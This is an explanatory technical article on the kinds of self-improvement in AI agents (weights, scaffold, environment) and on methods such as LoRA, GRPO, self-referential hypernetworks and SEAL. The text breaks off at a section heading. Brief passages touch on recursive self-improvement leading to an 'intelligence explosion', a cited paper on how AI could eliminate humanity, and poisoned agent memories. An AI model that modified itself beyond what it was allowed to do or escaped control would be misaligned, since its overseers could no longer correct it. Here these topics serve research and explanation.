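# Kinds of self-improvement in AI agents: changing the weights, the handling of tasks or the environment

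## What an AI agent can change about itself

An AI agent is a computer system that works on a task over several steps: it observes its situation, chooses an action, carries it out and observes the result. In most current agents, a large language model makes the decisions. A self-improving agent also uses the record of its own work (attempts, errors, scores) to change itself and do better later. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) limits self-improvement to updates that come from the agent's own experience and have a lasting effect on its behavior. This excludes training on data that engineers picked in advance, although such training also improves a model.

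*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, found fewer than ten papers on the subject per quarter in early 2024 and about 500 in the second quarter of 2026. The similar-sounding terms "self-refine", "self-reward", "self-play" and "self-evolve" name quite different operations, with quite different risks. It helps to sort them by what the agent changes, which can be the numbers inside its model, the way it goes about tasks, or (less obviously) the tasks and surroundings it learns from.

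### Weights, scaffold and environment

The model's weights, written θ, are the numbers inside the neural network that determine how it responds to input. A language model has billions of them. The model retains nothing between calls unless something outside it keeps a record.

An agent can change its scaffold, S, which consists of the instructions that precede every request, the memory files, the tools the model can call, and the code that controls what happens and when. Many papers call the scaffold the harness.

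The environment, E, is where the agent acts and gets its results. Gao and colleagues define it as a partially observable Markov decision process, which consists of the possible goals, the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, the part of the state the agent can see, and the feedback it receives. For a coding agent, E includes the repository, the bug report and the test suite.

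Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write an agent as all three parts together, with a version number k. With θ and S standing for their model and harness:

$$A_k = (\theta_k, S_k;\ E_k)$$

The semicolon separates the agent proper from its surroundings.

The formula deliberately omits the agent's running state, which includes the conversation so far, a half-finished plan and whatever the model has figured out since the task began. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, do not count this state as part of the agent, because the agent normally discards it when the task ends. An agent that notices and corrects a mistake halfway through a task does that task better, but it has not improved in their sense, because it will start the next task from the same place.

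For lasting changes, Liu and colleagues give a general update rule:

$$X_{k+1} = I_k(X_k;\ \Phi_k)$$

X is the part that changes. Φ is the feedback, such as test results, a person's rating, another model's criticism or a log of what went wrong. I is the improver, the procedure that uses the feedback to turn the old version of X into a new one. It proposes a change, tries it out and decides whether to keep it. An improver can be a training script, a prompt that tells the agent to reflect on its failures, or an elaborate search program.

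Putting different parts in the place of X gives the three kinds of change.

In parameter-level change X is θ. Training alters the weights and the scaffold stays as it was.

In task-level change, X is S (with one exception, described below). The model is frozen, meaning its weights do not change, and the agent gets new instructions, memories, tools or control code. Ren and colleagues point out that the agent's role differs between task-level change and weight change. An agent can rewrite its instruction file directly, but to change its weights it supplies experience, which a separate optimization procedure turns into new weights.

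In environment-driven change, X is the environment E, which changes in response to the agent. A harder set of exercises doesn't improve the agent until practice on them changes its weights θ or scaffold S, so environment-driven improvement always requires one of those changes too. "Environment-driven" describes what started the improvement, whereas "parameter-level" and "task-level" mostly describe what changed in the agent, so real systems often fit two labels.

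### One fault and three repairs

Suppose an agent fills in invoices through an online form that requires 4 March 2026 to be written as 2026-03-04. The agent keeps writing 03/04/2026, which the form rejects. If a user corrects it, it will use the right format for the rest of the conversation, but the correction is stored only in the running state and is lost on a restart. There are three options for a lasting repair, and each can be judged by whether it survives a restart and whether it survives a change of model.

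The first option is to retrain the model on its own attempts until it favors the format that the form accepts. The new weights are saved in a file, so the repair survives a restart. It is lost when the model is changed, because the adjustments to the old network's weights are meaningless in a network with a different layout or training history. Only the training data carries over, and someone has to run the training again. Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as slow, expensive and global in their effects. Global effects matter even for a fault this small, because the retrained agent could start writing dates as 2026-03-04 in letters to customers.

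The agent could instead write itself a note: "In this form, write dates as year-month-day." The note survives a restart provided that the scaffold saves it and loads it the next time. It also survives a change of model, at least as text. Whether the new model heeds it is another matter, and Liu and colleagues stress that writing a useful update and benefiting from it are separate things, since the benefit depends on a model that can follow what the scaffold gives it. If the note turns out to be wrong, anyone can read it and delete the line. (Notes have failures of their own. Ren and colleagues list poisoned memories, where bad material gets into the store, and instructions that work only in one exact wording.)

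Practice tasks are the third option. If the agent fails on dates, a task generator can produce invoices full of difficult ones, such as leap days, year ends and dates from source documents that put the day first. These tasks are files outside the agent, so they survive both a restart and a change of model. But the improvement lasts only as long as the retrained weights or notes that result from the practice. After a change of model, the old tasks might also target a fault that the new model never had. A generator that responds to the agent's performance would then produce tasks for the new model's errors instead.

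### Two ambiguous labels

"Environment-driven" can mean that the environment supplies the feedback. The form rejects a date and the agent learns from the rejection, but the form doesn't change. Liu and colleagues call this environment-grounded feedback, and their examples include programs run against tests and answers checked against a key. The phrase can also mean that the environment itself changes, as when the task generator produces new invoices. Liu and colleagues classify this separately as environment evolution, or as co-evolution when the agent and the environment keep adapting to each other. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction, using "agent–environment co-evolution" for cases where the tasks, the feedback and the space of interaction adapt as well as the agent.

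Whether an environment gives an agent feedback is independent of whether the environment changes. A fixed test suite can score an agent for years, and people can grade an agent by hand while its tasks keep changing. From here on, "environment-driven" means that the environment changes in response to the agent. If the term also covered environments that only give feedback, it would include nearly every system that learns from a test result and would be useless for classifying them. The definition also excludes a list of exercises that gets harder on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the agent does.

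"Task-level" is worse, because it has at least three senses in circulation.

Self-improvement can mean a correction within one task. In Self-Refine, a well-known method, one model writes a draft, criticizes it and revises it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls this local improvement, and Liu and colleagues insist that even a saved draft does not count as improvement of the agent unless something reusable also changed. Self-improvement can also mean a retained procedure, such as a note about dates or a tool that the agent wrote. Finally, it can mean a learned ability to adapt. Meta-learning aims to produce this ability by training a system across many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one.

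Gao and colleagues instead divide the field by whether self-improvement happens during a task or between tasks. Sorting by time shows that a weight change can last only minutes, while a line in a memory file can last for years. In Test-Time Self-Improvement, a 2025 method by Acikgoz and colleagues, the agent identifies an input it is unsure about, writes a similar training example, briefly updates its weights, and then resets them.

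Below, "task-level change" covers retained procedures and learned abilities to adapt, but not corrections that end with the task. The learned ability to adapt is the exception mentioned earlier, since training often stores it in θ, which would make it parameter-level if storage were the only criterion. It counts as task-level here because it improves how the agent handles unfamiliar tasks, though the two categories overlap under any definition.

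### LoRA: a small change to large weights

Some self-improving systems retrain a large model in full, which means adjusting every one of its weights and storing a complete new copy. Others, including Test-Time Self-Improvement, use a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, which takes less computation and storage.

Much of a language model consists of large matrices that multiply whatever passes through them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left each such matrix W as it was and trained only an addition to it, in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

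$$W \rightarrow W + BA$$

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 as many as W. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same rank and cites the same width, so these are ordinary values. But adding BA can change the matrix's output in at most eight independent directions. At the start of training, A holds random numbers and B holds zeros, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as before.

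LoRA relies on the assumption that adapting a trained model takes few independent directions of change. Hu and colleagues found that the method worked in the cases they tried. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the smaller RoBERTa model averaged 87.2 with 0.3 million trained numbers, compared with 86.4 when all 125 million were trained. The second figure comes from earlier publications, so the 0.8-point difference is weak evidence that LoRA performs better, but LoRA clearly did not lose much. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, they cut the file for one adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 on only some of the matrices.

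LoRA also makes a change to the weights about as easy to undo as a change to the scaffold, because the adapter is a separate file. An engineer can add BA into W so that the model runs at its normal speed, subtract it to recover the original, or swap in a different adapter for a different job. An adapter that changes a date habit is still harder to read than a note, because nothing in its 65,536 numbers looks like a rule about dates. It also depends on the W it was trained with, so changing the model still loses it.

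### GRPO: learning from a group of attempts

LoRA determines only where a weight change goes. Many self-improving systems use reinforcement learning to determine what the change should be. The model attempts a task and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the choices in well-rewarded attempts more likely.

A reward of 0.6 is hard to interpret alone. It might be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one, so the method needs a baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older standard method, trains a second network to predict the reward, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. Each attempt i gets an advantage:

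$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Let the invoice agent try the same form four times, and let the form accept the first and last attempts. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. Their mean is 0.5, every reward lies 0.5 away from it, and the standard deviation is therefore also 0.5. The advantages come out as +1, −1, −1, +1. (This divides the squared deviations by the number of attempts, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Code that divides by one fewer gets ±0.87, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

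Training then raises the probability of the word fragments in the two accepted attempts and lowers it for those in the two rejected ones. Every fragment in an attempt gets the same advantage, including the many that had nothing to do with the date, so it takes many groups to separate the effect of the date format from that of unrelated fragments. To keep the model from changing too abruptly, GRPO clips the ratio between a fragment's new and old probabilities, which removes the incentive to push the ratio beyond a narrow band. It also adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. In *DeepSeekMath*, the model made 64 attempts at each of about 144,000 questions, and its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

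The model learns nothing from a group's rewards when every attempt earns the same reward. If all four attempts fail, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and every advantage is zero, as it is when all four succeed. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) describes how most attempts at hard tasks earn no reward, so the group gives little guidance. If an agent succeeds at a task once in a hundred tries, about 92% of groups of eight will contain no successes. If it succeeds half the time, fewer than 1% of groups of that size will be all successes or all failures.

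GRPO gives rare successes a large weight. One success among 64 attempts gets an advantage of about +7.9, and each failure gets about −0.13. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, treats this as a bias, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. Even so, tasks of medium difficulty waste the fewest attempts. Which tasks those are changes as the agent improves, and this is a reason to adjust the supply of tasks to the agent's current ability.

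### When the improver improves

The improver stayed the same in all three date repairs, so the training script or the rule for writing notes would handle the next fault the same way. Self-improvement becomes recursive when the improver gets better too, so that I changes in the update rule along with θ, S or E. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits this meaning to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2007, which define recursive self-improvement by growth in the capacity to improve, beyond better performance on tasks. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) tests for this by whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. A note about dates fails this test, but a rewrite of the instructions by which the agent turns failures into notes would pass if the agent went on to use it.

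The idea of self-improvement long predates these systems. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, but he gave no procedure for it. *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (Schmidhuber, 2020) recounts an early attempt at one, Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis. The thesis took genetic programming, which breeds programs by varying them and keeping the ones that score well, and applied it to itself to breed better breeding methods, with further levels stacked on top. Computers at the time were too weak to get far with it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) then described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite serves its goal better than carrying on unchanged.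 Such a rewrite is optimal relative to the program's axioms and resources, but the program cannot adopt an improvement, however good, unless it can prove the improvement's value.

Good's argument does not require a single program that edits its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about a research organization of AI agents, people and automated evaluators, where the process as a whole is recursive if each cycle's results add to the capacity for the next. This makes it unclear what counts as the improver, even in small systems. When an agent's model writes its notes, a better model may write better notes even if the note-writing rule stays the same. Whether the improver has changed then depends on whether the model counts as part of it.

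*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes a fixed-improver control to test whether changing the improver increases the gains. One run keeps the original improver while the rest of the system improves, and another lets the improver change too. Liu and colleagues report two similar experiments. In the first, MetaRSI-v1, a system for automated AI research, gained 7.2 points in its second round with an updated improver and 4.9 with the old one. Over five rounds it gained 26.2 and 20.7 points, respectively, though the gain per round shrank in both cases, and these figures don't account for the resources used to update the improver. In the second, a research agent discovered by the system AIDE² replaced the improver that had produced it. After three 50-step runs with each improver, the scores were about 0.780 and 0.782, too close to tell the two apart.

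## Self-referential hypernetworks: networks that generate changes to their own weights

When the invoice agent's model was retrained, a separate training script computed the new weights. Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues (2025) moved part of this job into the network in *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves*. Each of their networks generates random changes to a copy of itself and determines how large they are. A procedure outside the network then keeps the copies that do best at a task.

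The main obstacle is that a network has far more weights than outputs, so it cannot output a new value for every weight at once. Much of the history of these systems consists of ways around this limit.

### One network that writes another

A hypernetwork is a neural network whose output is the weights of another network, usually called the main network. Precursors include a network Schmidhuber described in 1992, which produces "fast weights" for a second network, and HyperNEAT, a 2009 method that evolves a small network to compute a connection's weight from its coordinates. In *HyperNetworks*, Ha, Dai and Le (2016) trained the hypernetwork and the main network together by gradient descent, which moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error.

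Ordinary training adjusts the main network's weights Θ directly. With a hypernetwork H, as *A Brief Review of Hypernetworks in Deep Learning* (2023) explains, training adjusts only the hypernetwork's own weights Φ, and the main network uses whatever comes out:

$$\Theta = H(z;\ \Phi)$$

The input z tells the hypernetwork what to write weights for. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) lists task descriptions, network architectures, class labels and plain noise among the inputs in use. (Some hypernetworks write LoRA adapters for language models.)

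In Ha and colleagues' smallest example, a hypernetwork generates the 7 × 7 × 16 × 16 = 12,544 weights in the second layer of a network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard beginner's dataset. The hypernetwork starts from four learned numbers that represent this layer. Sixteen small matrices each turn them into a new list of four numbers, and one shared output layer turns each list into 784 weights. The small matrices have 320 parameters and the output layer has 3,920, so the hypernetwork is about a third of the size of the layer it generates. The classifier reached 99.24% accuracy, compared with 99.28% with ordinary training.

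The compression reduces accuracy more on harder problems. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Ha and colleagues cut one network's parameters from 2.24 million to 0.15 million, and its error rate rose from 5.66% to 7.23%.

This hypernetwork could not generate all its own weights, though. It saves parameters by using the same output layer sixteen times. Each time, that layer produces 784 numbers using 3,920 parameters, and any layer that computes each output from several inputs also has more parameters than outputs.

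### A network that predicts its own weights

A quine is a computer program that prints its own source code. Chang and Lipson (2018) built a neural version in *Neural Network Quine*. It avoids the size obstacle by producing one weight at a time. The network takes the position of a weight as input and outputs a prediction of that weight's value. Running the network once for every position produces a full copy of its weights.

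Chang and Lipson's network had 20,100 weights, and its input was a list of 20,100 numbers, all zero except for a 1 marking the position of the weight to predict. Connecting that list to the 100 units of the first layer takes about two million more numbers. If these were trainable weights, the network would have to predict them too, so the list would need more positions, which would require still more connections. Chang and Lipson avoided this by choosing these numbers at random and keeping them fixed, so the network copies all of its weights except these.

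They trained it to reduce the total squared difference between predicted and actual weights:

$$L = \sum_c \left(f_\Theta(c) - \Theta_c\right)^2$$

Here c is a position, Θ_c the weight stored there and f_Θ(c) the network's prediction. Every training step changes the weights that the network is supposed to predict, so the target keeps moving. Ordinary training reduced the loss from 90.16 to 32.10. Alternating between training and overwriting the weights with their predicted values reduced it to 0.86, a typical error of 0.0065 per weight. With overwriting alone, the weights quickly shrank to zero. A network of zeros predicts zero everywhere, so it replicates itself perfectly but can do nothing else.

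Chang and Lipson then trained a quine to classify MNIST digits as well as copy its own weights. It reached 90.41% accuracy, compared with 96.33% for an identical network without the copying task. With further training, its classification kept improving, but its copying error increased sharply.

Copying errors get worse when the copies make copies. Pedersen and colleagues describe quines as becoming infertile after some generations, as the errors leave the descendants unable to do their second task. They also describe a 2021 remedy by Randazzo and colleagues, who copied some weights exactly and trained the network so that a slightly damaged parent still produced a nearly undamaged child.

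Even a perfect quine would not improve, because it is trained to reproduce its existing weights. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) objects that such a network cannot produce evolution on its own and doubts that it truly replicates itself. The objection seems partly right, because a program outside the network has to go through the weight positions, collect the predictions and install them.

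### A matrix that rewrites itself as it runs

Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, revived a design that Schmidhuber had proposed in the early 1990s. Their network changes its weights with every input it reads. One matrix W turns the input x_t into the ordinary output y_t and into three further items that specify the change, namely a key k_t, a query q_t and a learning rate β_t:

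$$y_t,\ k_t,\ q_t,\ \beta_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(x_t)$$

$$\bar v_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(k_t), \qquad v_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(q_t)$$

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)\,(v_t - \bar v_t)\otimes\phi(k_t)$$

The function φ converts a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to one, and σ maps the learning rate to a value between 0 and 1. The update shifts the matrix's output for the key from v̄ toward v, its current output for the query. If φ(k) selected a single column of W, that column would move a fraction σ(β) of the way to v. In practice φ(k) spreads the change over several columns. In the experiments with games, σ(β) stayed between 0.50 and 0.65.

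The outer product, written ⊗, solves the size problem. It multiplies every number in one list by every number in another, so lists of 300 and 100 numbers specify 30,000 changes, but these changes follow a single pattern, as in a LoRA adapter of rank 1. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) proved in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* that a network that updates all its own variables must similarly use at least some of them more than once, because it has no spare ones to compute the updates from.

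Irie and colleagues compared their matrix with DeltaNet, a similar design in which a fixed matrix rewrites a second one. Both reached 47.0% accuracy on a single task, which was to sort images into five kinds after seeing one example of each. When the images switched midway from handwritten characters to photographs, the self-referential matrix scored 53.3% on the photographs and DeltaNet scored 50.4%. On unseen levels of six video games, the self-referential matrix scored 20.0, DeltaNet 18.6, and the self-referential design with self-modification removed 15.3. The standard deviations were between 1.7 and 1.9 points, so self-modification clearly helped, but the lead over DeltaNet is uncertain.

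Gradient descent trained only the starting matrix, W₀. The matrix made every later change itself, but in the games Irie and colleagues erased these changes at the end of each episode. By the definition used here, the changes are therefore adaptations within a task, and the lasting improvement is the ability to adapt that gradient descent put into W₀. Irie and colleagues also warn that the matrix's changes are not guaranteed to preserve its training objective in the long run.

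A matrix that controls its own updates can also grow uncontrollably. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) built a language-model component that learns its own update rule. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to images in *VisionHOPE*, but the unrestricted version made training unstable. Each update multiplies the stored matrices by a factor that those matrices helped to produce. If the factor enlarges them, the larger matrices help produce the next factor, and the growth can compound across an image. Peng and colleagues split the factor into a part that retains old content, limited to a strength of α (the fraction retained), and a part that injects new content, limited to 1 − α. Because these limits add up to one, no step can enlarge the stored matrices.

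It is less clear whether self-reference adds anything when gradient descent sets the starting weights. Kirsch and Schmidhuber showed that a large enough network with ordinary memory can do everything a self-referential network can, by holding the self-referential network's weights in its memory and carrying out the same steps. They therefore tried self-reference without gradient descent. A randomly initialized network modified itself as it ran, and the system stored the resulting versions and gave more running time to those that earned more reward. On CartPole, a standard test in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright, the system learned faster than a method that added random noise to the network's weights and kept the improvements, but it kept the pole up for only about 100 steps.

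### Copies with self-generated mutations

Pedersen and colleagues also rely on selection, but within an evolutionary algorithm. This kind of algorithm keeps a population of candidates, gives each one a score, called its fitness, and makes slightly altered copies of the best. Normally a separate program draws the alterations, or mutations, at random, but in this system each candidate generates the mutations for its own offspring.

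The candidates for self-reference are graph hypernetworks, which can generate weights for many different architectures. *Parameter Prediction for Unseen Deep Architectures* (2021) describes the original version, which represents a network as a graph whose nodes are operations, such as convolutions. Information passes through the graph in the order the operations run, then in reverse, so that each node's description reflects the nodes around it. An output layer then turns each description into weights. A graph hypernetwork can itself be represented as a graph, so it can take its own graph as input.

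Each candidate contains two hypernetworks that share this graph-reading part. A deterministic one reads the graph of a policy network, the small network that chooses actions in the task, and writes its weights. The policy's score becomes the candidate's fitness. A stochastic one reads the candidate's own graph and writes random changes. To make a child, the system copies the parent exactly and adds the changes. For the weights θ_i at node i, this amounts to

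$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + m_i\,\text{clip}(R z_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

The numbers in z_i are random with an average of zero, and the candidate computes a standard deviation for each one from its description of the node. The matrix R is the output layer. Clipping keeps each result between −0.1 and 0.1, and the mutation rate m_i, which the candidate also computes, scales it down. The system always adds the last term, ε_i, which is noise with a standard deviation of 0.001.

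R is random and fixed, which gets around the size obstacle. An output layer that turns 32 numbers into n weights needs 32n weights of its own. If the candidate also had to write new values for that layer, n would have to be at least 32n, which is impossible. With R fixed, the candidate has to write values only for the other weights. Chang and Lipson had likewise kept the random connections at the input of their quine fixed. The drawback is that the changes at a node (before clipping and noise) can only be mixtures of the patterns in R, and R cannot evolve.

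Starting from an exact copy also avoids the prediction errors of a quine, which has to reproduce every weight, because these candidates produce only the differences, which are supposed to be random.

To keep mutation from stopping, each node in two of the three main experiments computes five mutation rates between 0 and 1 and uses the largest. Reducing mutation requires lowering all five rates, but raising any one restores it. Even if all five fall to zero, the added noise allows mutation to resume. The rates depend on weights that the child inherits, so selection acts on them indirectly. Once a candidate has a good policy, large mutations mostly ruin it, so parents with low rates leave more surviving offspring. After the task changes and the old policy fails, small mutations help little, so lines with higher rates have the advantage.

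### Reversed controls and a four-legged robot

Pedersen and colleagues designed CartPole-Switch to make such a change as abrupt as possible. Evolution runs for 1,500 generations. At generation 600 the controls reverse, so the output that used to push the cart left now pushes it right, and at generation 1,000 they return to normal. The population has 30 members. The best ten survive each generation and produce two offspring each. A perfect score is 500 steps.

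Performance collapsed after each switch, but in all ten runs the population again produced candidates with perfect scores, mostly within a few generations. None of the five other methods recovered consistently from both switches. OpenES scored well at the end of the run only because it never adapted to the reversed controls and kept its original solution, which became correct again at generation 1,000. GESMR, which evolves a set of mutation rates alongside the candidates, produced by far the most varied populations, so variety alone does not explain the recoveries.

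The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-generated mutations, because the competing methods evolved the policy's weights directly. The graph hypernetworks generate their own mutations, but they also produce the policy through a hypernetwork, where one change can alter many policy weights together. That might make it easier to reverse a whole policy, even with ordinary mutations. Mutating the same graph hypernetworks with random noise would separate the two effects. Kirsch and Schmidhuber ran a control of this kind, and self-modification did better than random noise on CartPole but not on a simpler task, choosing between two options with fixed payoffs.

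LunarLander-Switch uses the same schedule on a harder task, landing a small rocket with three engines. Reversing the order of the four outputs makes the output for "do nothing" fire an engine, for example. In all three runs, a population of 300 recovered quickly from both switches. The average distance between members of the population peaked shortly after each switch, as in CartPole-Switch. This fits the idea that selection raises the mutation rates when the task changes, although distance between members is only indirect evidence of the rates.

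The task stays the same in Ant-v5, where a simulated four-legged robot has to learn to walk. A robot that stands still scores about 1,000 points because it avoids the penalties for falling, and the populations were stuck at that score for varying lengths of time. When a run got past it, the variation in its population dropped sharply. After 1,000 generations, the runs had consistently passed 2,000 points and were still improving. At that level the robot walks, but not especially well, since about 4,000 points are possible.

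None of these environments responds to the agent. The switches come at generations 600 and 1,000 however well the population is doing, so the improvement is parameter-level and not environment-driven. (POET, by contrast, is a system whose environments change along with the agents in them.)

### How much of the process is inside the network

In these systems the network generates the changes, but the part of the improver that selects which ones to keep is outside the network. Pedersen and colleagues' program makes the copies, runs the task, ranks the scores and removes the losers. The researchers chose the population size, the number of offspring, the limits on mutation, the architecture and the task. A candidate network cannot change any of these.

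The proposals also make no use of feedback. The stochastic hypernetwork receives the candidate's own graph and random numbers but not the candidate's score, so a candidate that has just failed mutates in the same way as before. Information about what works enters only through selection. The self-referential weight matrix, by contrast, receives the correct answers as part of its input in the image experiments and can base its changes on them.

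The system is recursive in a narrow sense, since a mutation that survives can alter the size and pattern of mutations in the next generation. How independent this makes the system depends partly on definitions. Kirsch and Schmidhuber, who also left only selection outside the network, considered it an open question whether their selection rule was itself a minimal optimizer. In a toy experiment by Pedersen and colleagues, an agent moves on a grid whose best spot shifts midway. The best candidate in the first half left no lasting descendants, and the eventual winner came from a parallel line that had separated before the shift. The population adapted, but maintaining a population is one of the jobs done from outside the network.

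Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that running a network to produce each set of changes takes far more computation than drawing random numbers, so the two methods use different amounts of computation over the same number of generations. The hypernetworks also grow quickly with the policy. The deterministic hypernetwork's output layer must be large enough for the policy's largest node, and the stochastic one's must be large enough for the largest node in the rest of the candidate, which is usually the deterministic hypernetwork's output layer.

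Suppose that each output layer takes 32 inputs. A policy layer that connects 32 units to 32 others has 1,024 weights, so the deterministic output layer needs about 33,000 weights and R needs about a million. For a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix from a language model, the deterministic output layer would need 537 million weights and R would need 17 billion. Pedersen and colleagues suggest making the deterministic output layer fixed and random too, so that the stochastic hypernetwork no longer has to generate changes for it.

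The tested policies are far smaller, with one to three hidden layers of 32 units. Based on the layer sizes, they have roughly 200 weights for CartPole, 1,500 for LunarLander and 3,300 for Ant. The results show that mutation can work from inside very small networks, but they provide little evidence about models with billions of weights.

Ren and colleagues argue that self-modification in general was hard to scale up because earlier systems had to search among raw weights or low-level code, where the number of possible changes is enormous. A language model can propose a change to itself in words, which leaves far fewer options to search.

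## SEAL: a language model that writes its own training data

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose changes to its own weights in ordinary text. Their system, SEAL, gives the model a new passage or task, and the model responds with a "self-edit", which contains training examples, training settings such as the learning rate, or both. Standard gradient descent then uses the self-edit to train a LoRA adapter, which changes the model's weights. This avoids the size obstacle that limited the hypernetworks, because the model outputs a page of text instead of the new weights.

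Language models don't write especially good self-edits without training. SEAL trains them to write better ones by checking how each self-edit affects a copy of the model trained on it.

### From STaR to SEAL

A model that trains on its own output needs some kind of filter. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that self-generated text comes without labels, so something has to decide which outputs are good before training.

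In STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and the program kept the reasoning only if it ended in the known correct answer. When the model failed, the program gave it the answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. Training on the collected reasoning produced a model that could solve more questions, which supplied more reasoning for the next round. Liu and colleagues list several successors, including ReST, which also alternates between generating data and training on it, and V-STaR, which also uses the incorrect solutions, to train a verifier.

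Checking a text against an answer key can't show whether it is good training material, because even a perfectly accurate summary of a passage might teach a model almost nothing. SEAL therefore trains a copy of the model on each self-edit and then tests the copy.

### The inner and outer loops

Each training item in SEAL is a pair (C, τ). C is the context, such as a passage, and τ is the test, such as a set of questions about the passage with their correct answers. The inner loop scores one self-edit:

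1. The model, with weights θ, reads C and writes a self-edit SE.
2. A copy of the model trains on SE through a LoRA adapter, which gives it the weights θ′.
3. The copy takes the test τ. If C is a passage, the copy can't see it.
4. The program converts the result into a reward r and discards the adapter.

The outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits:

1. The program runs the inner loop on several self-edits for each of many contexts.
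2. It keeps the self-edits that earned a reward.
3. It trains the original model θ to write those self-edits when given the same contexts.
4. The updated model writes new self-edits, and the process repeats.

Suppose a passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 after nine years of construction. One self-edit repeats this sentence, and another adds that construction began in about 1923. If the test asks when construction began, the copy of the model trained on the second self-edit is more likely to answer correctly. The outer loop then makes the model more likely to state such implications when it writes self-edits for other passages.

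In the basic version, the reward is 1 if training on the self-edit improved the model's performance on the test and 0 if it didn't. Let K be the set of self-edits that earned a reward of 1. For N contexts with M self-edits each, the gradient that Zweiger and colleagues estimate for the outer loop then comes to

$$\nabla_\theta L \approx -\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{e \in K} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(e \mid C_e)$$

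Here C_e is the context that the self-edit e belongs to, and p_θ(e | C_e) is the probability that the model writes e for that context. Self-edits with a reward of 0 don't appear in the sum, so this is ordinary supervised training on the successful ones. Unlike GRPO, this method, called ReST^EM, doesn't lower the probability of below-average attempts. Zweiger and colleagues tried GRPO and PPO first but found the training unstable.

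The formula is an approximation because the gradient calculation ignores the reward's dependence on θ. A self-edit that teaches one version of the model something new may be useless to a later version that already knows it. To limit this problem, Zweiger and colleagues never reuse old rewards, so each round needs new self-edits and new tests.

### Questions about a passage that is no longer in view

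The larger of the two experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, and passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset based on Wikipedia. The model was prompted to write "a list of implications" of each passage, and the adapter was trained on both the passage and the list. The model then had to answer questions about the passage without having it in the prompt. It can answer SQuAD questions easily when the passage is included.

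Zweiger and colleagues ran two outer rounds of 50 passages each. For every passage the model wrote five self-edits, and the program kept the best one. They then tested the model on 200 other passages with 974 questions, either training a separate adapter for each passage or training once on all 200 together. The accuracies were:

| Material the model trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
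|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own implications, before outer-loop training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and the model's own implications, after outer-loop training (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, probably because a model needs to see a fact in hundreds to thousands of different forms to learn it (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2025, *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*). With one passage at a time, SEAL gained 13.5 points over training on the passage alone, but more than half its answers were still wrong. Adding implications accounted for 6.2 of those points, and learning to write better ones accounted for the other 7.3.

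Qwen2.5-7B's data worked about as well as GPT-4.1's, even though GPT-4.1 is a much stronger model. SEAL's 0.7-point lead amounts to about seven questions out of 974, which is effectively a tie. Its lead with 200 passages was larger in these June 2025 results, but it may not have lasted. SLT Creative's *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)* (2025), a web summary from shortly after the paper's revision, lists 58.2% for SEAL and 59.4% for GPT-4.1's data in that setting.

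The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the training. When Zweiger and colleagues asked for a "long list" of implications, the model scored 49.3% without outer-loop training, more than SEAL achieved with the original prompt. Asking the model to rewrite the passage in a few different ways gave 49.4% before outer-loop training and 55.6% after it. The outer loop may therefore have partly taught the model to write more, which adding one word to the prompt can also do. Two rounds of training still improved the score with all five prompts they tried, by 2.5 to 11.4 points. They used GPT-4.1 only with the original prompt, so the comparison doesn't show how well a stronger model's data would do with a better prompt.

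### Choosing the training settings for a puzzle

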